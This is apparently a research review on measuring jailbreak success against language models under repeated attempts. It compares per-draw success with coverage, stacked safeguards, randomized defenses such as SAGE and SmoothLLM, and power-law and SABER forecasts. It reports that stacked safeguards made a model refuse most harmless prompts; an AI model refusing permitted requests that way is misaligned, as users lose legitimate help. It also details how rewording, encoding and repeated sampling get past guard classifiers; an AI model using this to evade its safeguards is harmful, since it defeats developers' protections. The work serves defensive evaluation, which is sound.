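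A defense can block many prompts without preventing many successful attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads the target's internal activations, on Llama-2-7b-chat. The probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the pattern of successes and failures across those 800 prompts was almost the same as with no defense (a correlation of 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A simple text filter blocked only 295 of the same 800 prompts but changed the pattern much more (a correlation of 0.520). To measure how many successes a defense prevents, a tester has to send the same prompts to the undefended target.

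### A normalizer that raises the per-draw rate

Zhang and colleagues also built a text normalizer, which standardizes characters, capitalization and spacing before the request reaches the target. With the normalizer, per-draw success on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11.32% to 14.98% under an attack that relies on random character changes, even though normalization ought to help against such an attack. Coverage at 100 draws stayed at 89%.

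The likely reason is that random changes also make the request harder for the target to understand. The normalizer undid some of these changes and so gave the target a cleaner version of the harmful request, but all 100 prompts for a behavior still differed from one another afterwards.

Coverage at 100 draws didn't show the change because it was already close to saturation. At ten draws, coverage rose from 49.6% to 55.9%, and the median number of queries needed for a first success fell from 12.6 to 10.1, so the defense would have helped an attacker with few attempts.

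The rise in per-draw success isn't firmly established, because the 95% intervals overlap (8.5% to 14.5% without the normalizer, 11.6% to 18.6% with it). However, overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference when both tests use the same behaviors. The normalizer made little difference against the fixed encoding, where per-draw success went from 49.95% to 47.84% and coverage from 95% to 97%.

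### Stacking defenses

Developers often combine defenses, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In a small example, Zhang and colleagues placed WildGuard, another safety classifier, behind their normalizer on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Defense | Per-draw success | Coverage, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encoding | Normalizer | 47.84% | 97% |
| Fixed encoding | Normalizer and WildGuard | 26.27% | 58% |
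| Character changes | Normalizer | 14.98% | 89% |
| Character changes | Normalizer and WildGuard | 6.34% | 78% |

The added gate cut per-draw success by 45% under the fixed encoding and by 58% under character changes. Coverage, however, fell more under the fixed encoding, by 39 points compared with 11 under character changes. The measured benefit of adding a layer to a stack therefore depends on which number the tester uses.

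A common shortcut is to multiply the success rates of the separate layers. If 10% of draws get past each of two layers, the stack should let through 1%. This holds only if the failures are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that face the same prompts:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a draw gets past each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both chances are 10%, the stack lets through 1% of draws when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, which is no better than one layer alone.

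Some correlation comes just from how testers measure success. Suppose an undefended target complies with half of all attack prompts, and two independent gates each let through 10% of them. Tested separately, each defended system has a success rate of 5%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, which is too low because it counts the target's own refusals twice. The true rate with both gates in place is 50% × 10% × 10%, or 0.5%.

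Coverage depends on whether the layers fail on the same behaviors. The following imaginary cases each have 100 behaviors and a target that complies with every prompt that reaches it.

| How each layer fails | Per-draw, one layer | Per-draw, both | Coverage at 100 draws, one layer | Coverage at 100 draws, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a random 10% of draws, for every behavior | 10% | 1% | over 99.9% | 63.4% |
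| Always, on 10 behaviors; one behavior in common | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Always, on the same 10 behaviors | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always, on 10 behaviors; none in common | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In the top two rows, the stack has a per-draw success rate of 1%, and multiplying the layers' rates gives that figure correctly. But repeated attacks succeed at least once on an average of 63 behaviors in one row and on one behavior in the other.

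Layers can also fail together because some behaviors are easier to elicit than others. Suppose two layers each let through 20% of draws on the easier half of the behaviors, independently of each other, and none on the harder half. The stack then lets through 4% of draws on the easier half, or 2% overall. Each layer lets through 10% on average, so multiplying the two averages would predict 1%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for such shared failures in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. The safeguards were two text filters, two probes, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a defense that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt. They attacked each safeguard separately on 100 behaviors, using an automated search that tried hundreds of candidate prompts per behavior and submitted one for judging.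 With the guard model excluded, the difficulty of the behaviors explained 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards. No pair failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same attack both succeeded on the undefended model.

They then attacked the complete stack. They measured success as the share of behaviors whose final prompt worked, over three repeats. This measure resembles coverage because the attacker searches before submitting a prompt, but it is not taken over a fixed number of judged draws.

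| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defense | 74% |
| Best single safeguard, without the guard model | 65% |
| Six safeguards together, without the guard model | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |

Multiplying the separate success rates of the six weaker safeguards would have predicted about 14%, a quarter of the measured rate. One reason is that four of the six had little effect, each letting the target's own answer through on at least 770 of the same 800 attack prompts. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards combined, the result was too close to the guard model's own to show any benefit from the other six.

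A more careful prediction counts only the behaviors that broke under all six safeguards when each was tested alone. It gave 47%, still ten points below the measured 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, some of which change the prompt or the conditions under which the target answers. But luck in the search could produce a similar gap. Two runs against the undefended model each broke about 74% of behaviors, with a correlation of 0.62 between them. By the formula above, only about 67% would break in both runs, seven points fewer with no defense involved. The gaps for the four pairs of safeguards were seven to nine points.

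The guard model's strong result also depended on the attacker. A language model that rewrote the requests got past the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the original search, while using about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Every other safeguard did better against the language model than against the original search.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining SAGE with a gate, because each does well against an attack that breaks the other, but they have not tested the combination. If LlamaGuard-3 screened the original request before SAGE added its instruction, the fixed encoding could break at most about 14 behaviors on Llama, because only that many got through the gate. The result is harder to predict for an attack that both encodes the request and varies its wording. That attack broke 74 behaviors under SAGE alone and 57 under the gate alone, so between 31 and 57 behaviors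 broke in both tests. The combination might still protect some of these, since a single draw would have to beat both defenses, and the prompts that pass the gate may not be the ones that work against SAGE.

Stacking safeguards can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which neither number measures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* warns of this effect, but Zhang and colleagues measured only the effect on attacks. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the undefended Vicuna refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, it refused 60% of the prompts under at least one of them. With the safeguards stacked, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused under any single safeguard. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stacked system refused 398.

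## Where the difference between one draw and the next comes from

Repeating an attempt helps an attacker only if the next draw can turn out differently. The target may answer the same prompt differently, the attacker may change the prompt, or the defense may classify the same prompt differently. A defender can control some of these sources of variation but not others. A random judge can also score identical responses differently, but that is measurement error and gives the attacker nothing new.

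### The target's sampled answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. At a temperature of 1, it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. An early token can decide whether the answer becomes a refusal or a helpful reply, so repeated draws from the same prompt can produce both.

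Random sampling is enough to make many harmful requests succeed without any disguise. Zhang and colleagues sent each of 100 plain harmful requests to an undefended Llama-3.1-8B 100 times, with the same wording and a temperature of 1. For 52 of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

Many published attacks make little use of this. Nearly all the effort goes into searching for a better prompt, and the final prompt is then tested with a single greedy answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured what such tests miss. They ran five attacks on four small models with 100 HarmBench behaviors, and sampled many answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows their results for an attack that uses the target model's gradients to optimize text added to the request.

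| Target | Success with one answer | Success with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 6% | 37% |

Beyer and colleagues conclude that testing a single greedy answer overestimates robustness. It can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less safe with 50.

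The overestimate comes from trying only once, not from greedy decoding. Across all the experiments, greedy answers succeeded 16.43% of the time and single sampled answers 14.07%, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

More answers also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Beyer and colleagues checked 400 flagged answers by hand and found that only 54% to 59% were truly harmful, depending on the group. After correcting for this, they found that the success rate on Gemma still rose from 20% with one answer to 70% with 50. The corrected figure may still be too high if the judge tends to make the same mistake on many answers to one request.

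Only two of the five attacks tested consistently found better prompts through their searches. An attack that samples an answer at each step of its search can therefore appear to improve just because it makes more draws. One search step also takes as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the attack.

### A changed prompt

LlamaGuard-3 returned nearly the same verdict each time it received the same prompt, so an attacker has to change the prompt to succeed on the 86 behaviors it always blocked. Sampling more answers from the target can't help, because the blocked prompts never reach it.

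Zhang and colleagues tested this by rewording the request on every draw, without changing its meaning, and then applying the same encoding. The number of behaviors broken under LlamaGuard-3 rose from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54).

Additional tests with plain requests separate the effect of the encoding from that of the rewording. The table shows how many of the 100 behaviors were broken on Llama-3.1-8B.

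| Prompt | No defense | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, same on every draw | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain, reworded on every draw | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded, same on every draw | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded, reworded on every draw | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Rewording accounts for most of the attack's success against the gate. Once the wording varies, adding the encoding breaks only five more behaviors, with an interval of −8 to 17, so the encoding may add nothing. Against SAGE, the encoding matters most, raising the number of broken behaviors from 7 to 67. Rewording then adds seven more, again with an interval that includes zero (−2 to 16).

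The number of different prompts does not reliably predict how much an attacker gains. Random character changes and rewordings each produced about 100 different prompts per behavior, but which method worked better depended on the gate. LlamaGuard-3 let at least one prompt through for 53 behaviors under character changes and 86 under rewording. For WildGuard, placed behind the text normalizer, the numbers were 93 and 67. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that rewording would get more behaviors past both gates. A new prompt helps only if it changes something that affects that classifier's output. A defender can measure this without running the target or a judge, by counting the behaviors for which at least one prompt passes the gate.

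The target's sampling still matters for prompts that pass the gate. With the fixed encoding, WildGuard let the same 60 behaviors through on every draw, and the attack succeeded at least once on 58 of them. For all but one of these 58, it succeeded on some draws and failed on others, with a median of 39 successes in 100 draws. WildGuard's decisions didn't change, so the mixed results came from the target.

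Zhang and colleagues had also predicted that repeating a fixed prompt would not weaken this gate's protection relative to the undefended target, but it did slightly. Coverage with the gate rose from 53% of coverage without it at one draw to 61% at 100 draws. Under character changes, the figure rose from 56% to 88%.

### A random verdict inside the defense

Because SAGE's safety check is part of the target's own response, the target's sampling affects the verdict as well as the answer.

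To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues changed the target's temperature from 1 to 0 and kept the attack, the defense and the number of draws (100) the same. The attack used a fixed encoding, so sampling was the only intended source of variation. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, a defense that asks a separate language model whether the request is harmful. That model always runs at temperature 0, so the target's temperature can't affect its verdict. The table shows the number of behaviors broken at each temperature.

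| Target | No defense, 1 → 0 | SAGE, 1 → 0 | SelfDefend, 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Coverage falls even without a defense, because a temperature of 0 also removes the variation in the target's answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the undefended drop from each defense's drop. They use relative drops because the defenses start at very different levels. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE's coverage fell by 43 of 59 behaviors (73%) and undefended coverage fell by 13 of 96 (14%), a difference of 59 percentage points. For SelfDefend, the difference is 38% minus 14%, or about 25 points.

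| Target | SAGE, extra drop (95% interval) | SelfDefend, extra drop (95% interval) | 95% interval for SAGE minus SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 (44 to 73) | 25 (5 to 44) | 9 to 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76 (68 to 85) | −5 (−18 to 18) | 57 to 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 (64 to 93) | 8 (−7 to 24) | 49 to 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 (3 to 52) | 2 (−24 to 26) | −7 to 60 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result might vary. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly picked 100 behaviors at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and simulated new draws from each behavior's observed success rate. Each interval contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results. Each repetition used the same behaviors for every condition, so that differences in their difficulty didn't distort the comparison. The intervals are approximate because the simulation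 never produces a success for a behavior that had none in the original data.

On the three smaller targets, the interval for the difference is entirely above zero, so SAGE depended more on sampling than SelfDefend did. On the 70B model, the difference is 27 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 60. SAGE lost 11 of its 25 broken behaviors and SelfDefend 3 of its 18, so a few chance results could remove the gap. The interval for SAGE's own extra drop on this model is still above zero (3 to 52), which supports the claim that SAGE's random verdict helps the attacker there, but it doesn't establish that SAGE is more affected than SelfDefend. The order of the two defenses stays the same at smaller budgets, but those calculations reuse the same draws and so add little evidence.

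Subtracting the undefended drop doesn't fully isolate the effect of a random verdict. SelfDefend has an extra 25-point drop on Llama-3.1-8B even though its verdict can't change with the target's temperature. That drop must come from the target's answers to the prompts that got through, and part of SAGE's 59 points may have the same cause. Temperature can also change how likely the target is to comply, not just how random its answers are. Undefended coverage on Llama was still 83% at temperature 0, although only about half of individual draws succeeded at temperature 1.

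Because SelfDefend's verdict is fixed by construction, an effect could be expected from the two designs alone, but Zhang and colleagues argue that its size could not. SAGE's extra drop was 1.9 to 6.8 times the undefended drop. These ratios are somewhat inflated because undefended coverage was close to 100%, which left it little room to change. When they recalculated at smaller budgets, SAGE's extra drop stayed between 74 and 78 points on Gemma but ranged from 11 to 35 on the 70B model.

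Temperature can affect coverage with little effect on per-draw success. In an earlier round on Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE's per-draw success was 4.69% at temperature 1 and 4.76% at 0.5, while its coverage fell from 67% to 55%. The lower temperature produced about as many successes, but on fewer behaviors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LLM Self Defense, in which the target checks its finished answer in a second call. Its extra drops were 38 points on Llama, 23 on Gemma and 8 on Qwen, all smaller than SAGE's. They conclude that SAGE's weakness comes from combining the verdict and the answer in one response, rather than from using the target as its own judge. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because LLM Self Defense checks the answer while SAGE checks the request.

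Requiring an explicit verdict didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues changed SAGE's instruction to make the target end its assessment with a clear decision, coverage rose on all four targets, by 2 to 64 behaviors. They recommend a separate, deterministic check instead, but didn't measure how much computing time it takes or how many harmless requests it refuses. They also tested SelfDefend only with a fixed prompt, and the LlamaGuard-3 results suggest that a separate check could be much weaker against reworded requests.

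### Whether a defense should be random

The argument that randomness weakens a defense is older than SAGE. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made it for image classifiers, where the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel a picture. They call the effect the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

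Suppose a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability c on each try. The chance that it is right N times in a row is c^N, which keeps shrinking as N grows unless c is 1. A defender could instead choose the random numbers once and reuse them, so that the same image always gets the same label. On average, this fixed version is just as accurate on the first try, and further tries don't change its answer. If c is 95% for every image, the randomized version behaves like the hypothetical defense A, which repeated attempts almost always break eventually, while the fixed version behaves like defense B, which further attempts don't weaken. The fixed version may always get a particular image wrong, but its expected performance averaged over all images is no worse.

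Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes the most common label. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, through a classifier and split the results into groups that each voted on one label. Groups of 100, for example, gave 1,000 separate predictions per image, from which they could estimate c. As the number of tries grew, the randomized version became less accurate than the fixed version, which used the same noise every time. This happened at every group size they tested, including the 100 copies used in the original defense.

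Reusing the same noise might make a defense easier to attack for someone who knows its internals. Lucas and colleagues found almost no such effect for smoothing once the vote included about five copies. The effect was larger for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. Under attack, DiffPure classified 67% of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. This large 21-point loss is a reason to keep some randomness against an attacker who can design an input around known noise, though Lucas and colleagues emphasize that most of the protection remains without it.

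Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. An attacker who knows a single classifier can exploit its weaknesses, but if the defender picks at random between classifiers with different weaknesses, an input that fools one may fail against another. On CIFAR-10, their mixture was right 55% of the time under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a standard deterministic defense.

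However, Pinot and colleagues measure the average error on a single try. If an input fools one of two classifiers and the defender picks between them with equal probability on each try, the attack works half the time. The probability that it works at least once in ten tries is 99.9%. Their result is therefore most relevant when an attacker gets only one try or when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

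Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness has other advantages. It hinders attackers who lack access to the model's internals from learning from the model's responses. Smoothing's mathematical guarantees also depend on randomness and no longer hold if the noise is fixed.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defense for language models that uses the same idea. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Changing a small share of the characters in an optimized attack suffix often cut the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. If the reduction brings p well below 1/N, the defense protects against repeated attempts even though it is random.

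SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only if a limited number of character changes is enough to make the attack fail, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes. An attack that relies on the meaning of the text may not meet this condition. Researchers are still developing smoothing defenses. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), for example, offers a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defenses in general.

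As a compromise, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes choosing several sets of random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote over those same sets for every input. The same input then always gets the same label, and the classifier performs as well as the randomized version. For a language model, though, this would only make the defense give the same result for identical prompts. An attacker could still reword the request, as in the test that raised LlamaGuard-3's losses from 13 behaviors to 57.

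### Copies counted as separate draws

Without any of the three sources of variation, 100 draws are copies of one attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in their own earlier tests. Their encoding always produced the same prompt for a given behavior, and they had run the target at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The draws differed only because of small numerical effects in the software that processes requests in batches.

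The per-draw rates from those tests were still valid as single-shot success rates, but the coverage figures and query counts were invalid because they didn't describe an attacker making 100 separate attempts. When the draws are exact copies, they all succeed or all fail for a given behavior, so coverage at 100 draws is the same as at one. A defense could therefore appear to withstand repeated attacks without having been tested against them.

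Each stored response looked normal, so reading the responses would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues found it by counting how many different prompts they had sent. They then set the target's temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran all the tests.

As a check on any test with repeated draws, they recommend counting the distinct responses among each behavior's N draws, taking the median across behaviors, and dividing by N. A median of three distinct responses in 100 draws gives 0.03. In their repeated tests, the value was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the main conditions.

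A low value is harmless in two cases. A gate returns the same fixed refusal whenever it blocks a prompt, so if it blocks most draws, many responses will be identical even if every prompt was different. A target that refuses consistently can also produce nearly identical text each time, as Gemma did under SAGE. Zhang and colleagues treat a low value as a reason to investigate, since automatically rejecting such results would discard some of the strongest defense results.

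A high value does not prove that the draws were useful attempts, because the check counts any difference in the text. 100 refusals with slightly different wording would score 1.00.

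## How coverage grows with more attempts, and how far it can be predicted

When draws are separate attempts, coverage rises with the budget, but faster for some attacks than for others. The GPT-4.1-mini experiment in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* included random text changes and a language model trained to write text that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The random changes started with lower coverage but had overtaken the trained model by the 15th draw. After 200 draws, the random changes had broken 83.3% of 159 HarmBench requests and the trained model 66.9%. After 1,000 draws, the figures were 92.6% and 75.2%. The extra 800 draws broke more than half of the requests that had survived the random changes, but only a quarter of those that had survived the trained model.

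The order also depends on the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model was still slightly ahead after 1,000 draws (100% against 97.6%), probably because it had been trained to attack a closely related Llama model.

Measuring coverage directly at large budgets can take up to 1.6 million draws for a test of 159 requests with 10,000 draws each. The exact estimator also can't be used for budgets larger than the number of stored draws. Researchers have therefore looked for a pattern that would let them forecast coverage from a smaller test.

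### A power law for jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues fitted this formula to their best-of-N results:

−log(coverage) = a × N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If the formula holds, plotting −log(coverage) against N with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line, and b is how steeply the line falls. At high coverage, −log(coverage) is close to the share of behaviors still unbroken (at 90% coverage, it is 0.105 and the unbroken share is 0.10), so each tenfold increase in draws cuts the unbroken share by roughly the same factor.

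If b is 0.3, for example, −log(coverage) halves with every tenfold increase in N, so coverage of 50% at 100 draws would grow to about 71% at 1,000 and 84% at 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula as a forecast by fitting it to the first 1,000 draws and predicting coverage at 10,000 draws for text attacks and 7,200 for image and audio attacks. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were accurate for targets with low final coverage but consistently too low for those with high final coverage. On some targets, including GPT-4o, the measured curve bent slightly, and coverage grew faster than the power law.

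On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, coverage seemed to level off at large budgets. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their manual checks. The attack on a request stopped when the automated judge flagged a success. If a person later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken, even though no one had tried the remaining draws. The plateau is therefore not evidence that some requests were impossible to break.

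### Why many exponentials can look like a power law

For a single behavior with per-draw success probability p, the chance that all N draws fail is (1 − p)^N. This falls exponentially, so once N is well above 1/p it falls much faster than a power law. The power law appears only in the average over behaviors.

In a large hypothetical test set, half of the behaviors have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. The table compares it with a set in which every behavior has a p of 0.1%.

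| Draws per behavior | Unbroken, mixed set | Unbroken, every p at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | under 0.01% |

In the mixed set, the unbroken share halves with each tenfold increase in draws. This is a power law, even though each behavior's own chance of survival falls exponentially. Behaviors with p well below 1/N usually survive N draws and most others break, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of behaviors with p below 1/N. It follows a power law if behaviors become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold drop in p. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats this averaging effect as well established and credits it to Schaeffer and colleagues, among others.

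This can also explain why rankings reverse. If an attack succeeds easily on some behaviors and almost never on the rest, its coverage starts high and then grows slowly. Another attack with a lower average p can overtake it if fewer of its behaviors have a very small p.

### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses this reasoning in a forecasting method called SABER. The method assumes that the values of p across a test set follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to

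p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The two positive numbers α and β set the curve's shape. The share of behaviors with p below a small value x is roughly proportional to x^α, so a small α means many behaviors are very hard to break.

First, the tester makes n draws at each behavior and counts the successes, k. The tester then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of k successes in n draws is

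C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which scales the distribution so that its total probability is 1. This formula averages over every possible value of p. It therefore allows for the fact that a behavior with no successes in 100 draws might have a p of, say, 0.5%. Fitting a curve to the observed shares k/n would treat that behavior's p as exactly zero.

Finally, the tester uses the fitted distribution to forecast coverage. For large N, the expected unbroken share is approximately c × N^(−α), where c is a constant that depends on α and β. This is a power law, and at high coverage it is nearly the same as the one that Hughes and colleagues found by fitting curves. Dividing the unbroken share at N by the unbroken share at n removes c and gives the anchored rule, which performed best in most tests:

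coverage at N ≈ 1 − (1 − coverage at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of behaviors after 100 draws, and the fit gives an α of 0.4. To forecast coverage at 1,000 draws, the rule multiplies the unbroken 40% by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398. That leaves 15.9% unbroken, so the forecast coverage is about 84%.

The rule can also estimate how many draws are needed to reach a given coverage. The table shows how both forecasts depend on α, again starting from 60% coverage at 100 draws.

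| α | Coverage at 1,000 draws | Coverage at 10,000 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 102,400 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 93.7% | about 18,100 |
| 0.5 | 87.4% | 96.0% | 6,400 |

A small error in α changes the coverage forecast by a few points but can change the required number of draws by a large factor. The table also shows that coverage grows faster when α is larger. The SABER paper states the opposite in one passage, which contradicts its own formula.

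The main test covered all 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges. Using 100 draws per request, SABER forecast coverage at 1,000 draws with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 results average 1.66, as the abstract states.) SABER also worked with smaller test sets. With 40 requests instead of 159, its average error was 2.9 points.

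The baseline is weak. It uses the shortcut described earlier, which puts k/n into the repeated-trial formula. It therefore predicts that a behavior with no successes in 100 draws will never be broken, and that one with a single success will almost certainly be broken within 1,000. As a result, it predicts almost no growth beyond the coverage already seen at 100 draws. SABER's small error is still a good result, but the comparison mostly shows that assuming no growth is a mistake.

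There is less evidence for the reverse calculation. For three combinations, SABER used 200 draws per request to predict the budget needed for 95% coverage. It predicted 466, 382 and 197 draws, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are all close to the 200 draws already made, so the test doesn't show whether a prediction of 18,000 would be reliable.

A fitted α also applies only to the attack, target, judge and set of requests used to fit it.

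### Whether the power law holds

SABER assumes that the exponent α stays fixed as the budget grows. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that this can fail under a strong attack. They compared plain harmful requests with requests containing text that an automated attack had optimized. For plain requests, the unbroken share followed a power law. With the optimized text, the unbroken share on weaker models fell faster and fitted a formula with an extra exponential factor:

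C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here C, ν and μ are constants. The power law still held under attack on a stronger GPT model, but not on Llama-3.2-3B.

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviors that are hardest to break. If some behaviors have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack gives even the best-protected behavior some minimum p, no behavior's chance of surviving N draws can exceed (1 − minimum p)^N, and this exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.1%, the factor is 90% after 100 draws, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A forecast based on 100 draws could easily miss this exponential decline.

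Biroli disagrees, arguing that the first part of the curve is not a true power law and that the later exponential part can arise just because the test set is finite.

His model is based on the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a basic level of protection, and each altered version faces a further random barrier. The chance of success falls exponentially with the total barrier height. Across requests, the logarithm of p then approximately follows a bell curve. Extremely small values of p are rarer under this distribution than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising with N.

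In Biroli's measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two draws to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 draws, and showed no sign of settling. Ten times as many draws would break about a fifth of the remaining behaviors if the exponent were 0.1, and 99% of them if it were 2.

If the exponent rises, forecasts that assume a fixed exponent would be too low, and the earlier forecasts tended to be. Hughes and colleagues underestimated coverage on the targets that broke most often, and nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were below the true value. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when true coverage was 88.6%. These errors are consistent with Biroli's claim, but they could have other causes.

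Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the test set being finite, which means it has a hardest behavior. Once that behavior is the only one likely to be unbroken, the average over the set depends on it alone, and a single behavior's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. To check this, he recalculated the curve for random subsets of his requests. The exponential decline began at larger budgets for larger subsets, as it should if the size of the set causes the change.

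This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because Biroli tested different attacks. He mostly added random noise to the target's internal representation of the prompt, though he also checked character changes, and his model excludes attacks that optimize their prompts. An optimized attack might create a real minimum p. However, if it raises every p, it would also make the finite-set effect appear earlier, so comparing results with and without the attack can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing the optimized attack on larger sets would help. If the change to exponential decline kept coming later as the set grew, that would support Biroli. If there were a real minimum, the change would come by a certain budget, however large the set.

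Biroli also compared the two methods' forecasts on two small Qwen models. He fitted each method to 100 altered prompts per request and predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000. His model was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta distribution by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. When only 1% of behaviors are unbroken, an error of a factor of 1.9 changes coverage by no more than about one percentage point. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 draws. The Beta distribution may therefore be good enough for modest extrapolation even if its exponent is not strictly constant.

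His forecasts needed much more data than SABER's. They used 30,000 responses per request, 300 for each of 100 altered prompts, so the comparison is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about testing with few responses. When people checked a sample from one model, they agreed with only 14% of the successes that his main judge had flagged. They agreed with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge, and his model still did better than the Beta distribution when he used that judge.

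### A fit that missed its own data

Zhang and colleagues tried to extend their SAGE results beyond 100 draws with a modified version of SABER's distribution. Many behaviors had never broken, so they assumed that p was exactly zero for some share of behaviors and followed a Beta distribution for the rest. They chose the parameters by the method of moments, which matches summary statistics such as the mean and spread instead of finding the parameters that make the data most likely.

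| Target | Measured, 100 draws | Fitted, 100 draws | Forecast, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fit underestimated coverage at 100 draws on all three targets. Its forecasts for 1,000 draws were even lower than the coverage Zhang and colleagues had already measured at 100, although coverage cannot fall with more draws of the same attack. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger budgets. They thought the fit failed because some behaviors broke on nearly every draw while many others broke only rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not represent both groups.

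This result doesn't show that SABER's anchored rule fails, because that rule starts from the measured coverage and would give exactly 67% on Llama at 100 draws. SABER also has no separate group of behaviors with a p of zero, and it fits the complete success counts by maximum likelihood. Zhang and colleagues instead use the mean and spread, which depend heavily on the behaviors that break often, but growth beyond 100 draws depends on those that rarely break.

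The failure still matters because if a Beta distribution describes the data badly, the α that SABER takes from it may also be wrong, even if SABER starts from the correct coverage. SABER's published tests used models without an added defense such as SAGE, so its accuracy on defended systems is unknown.

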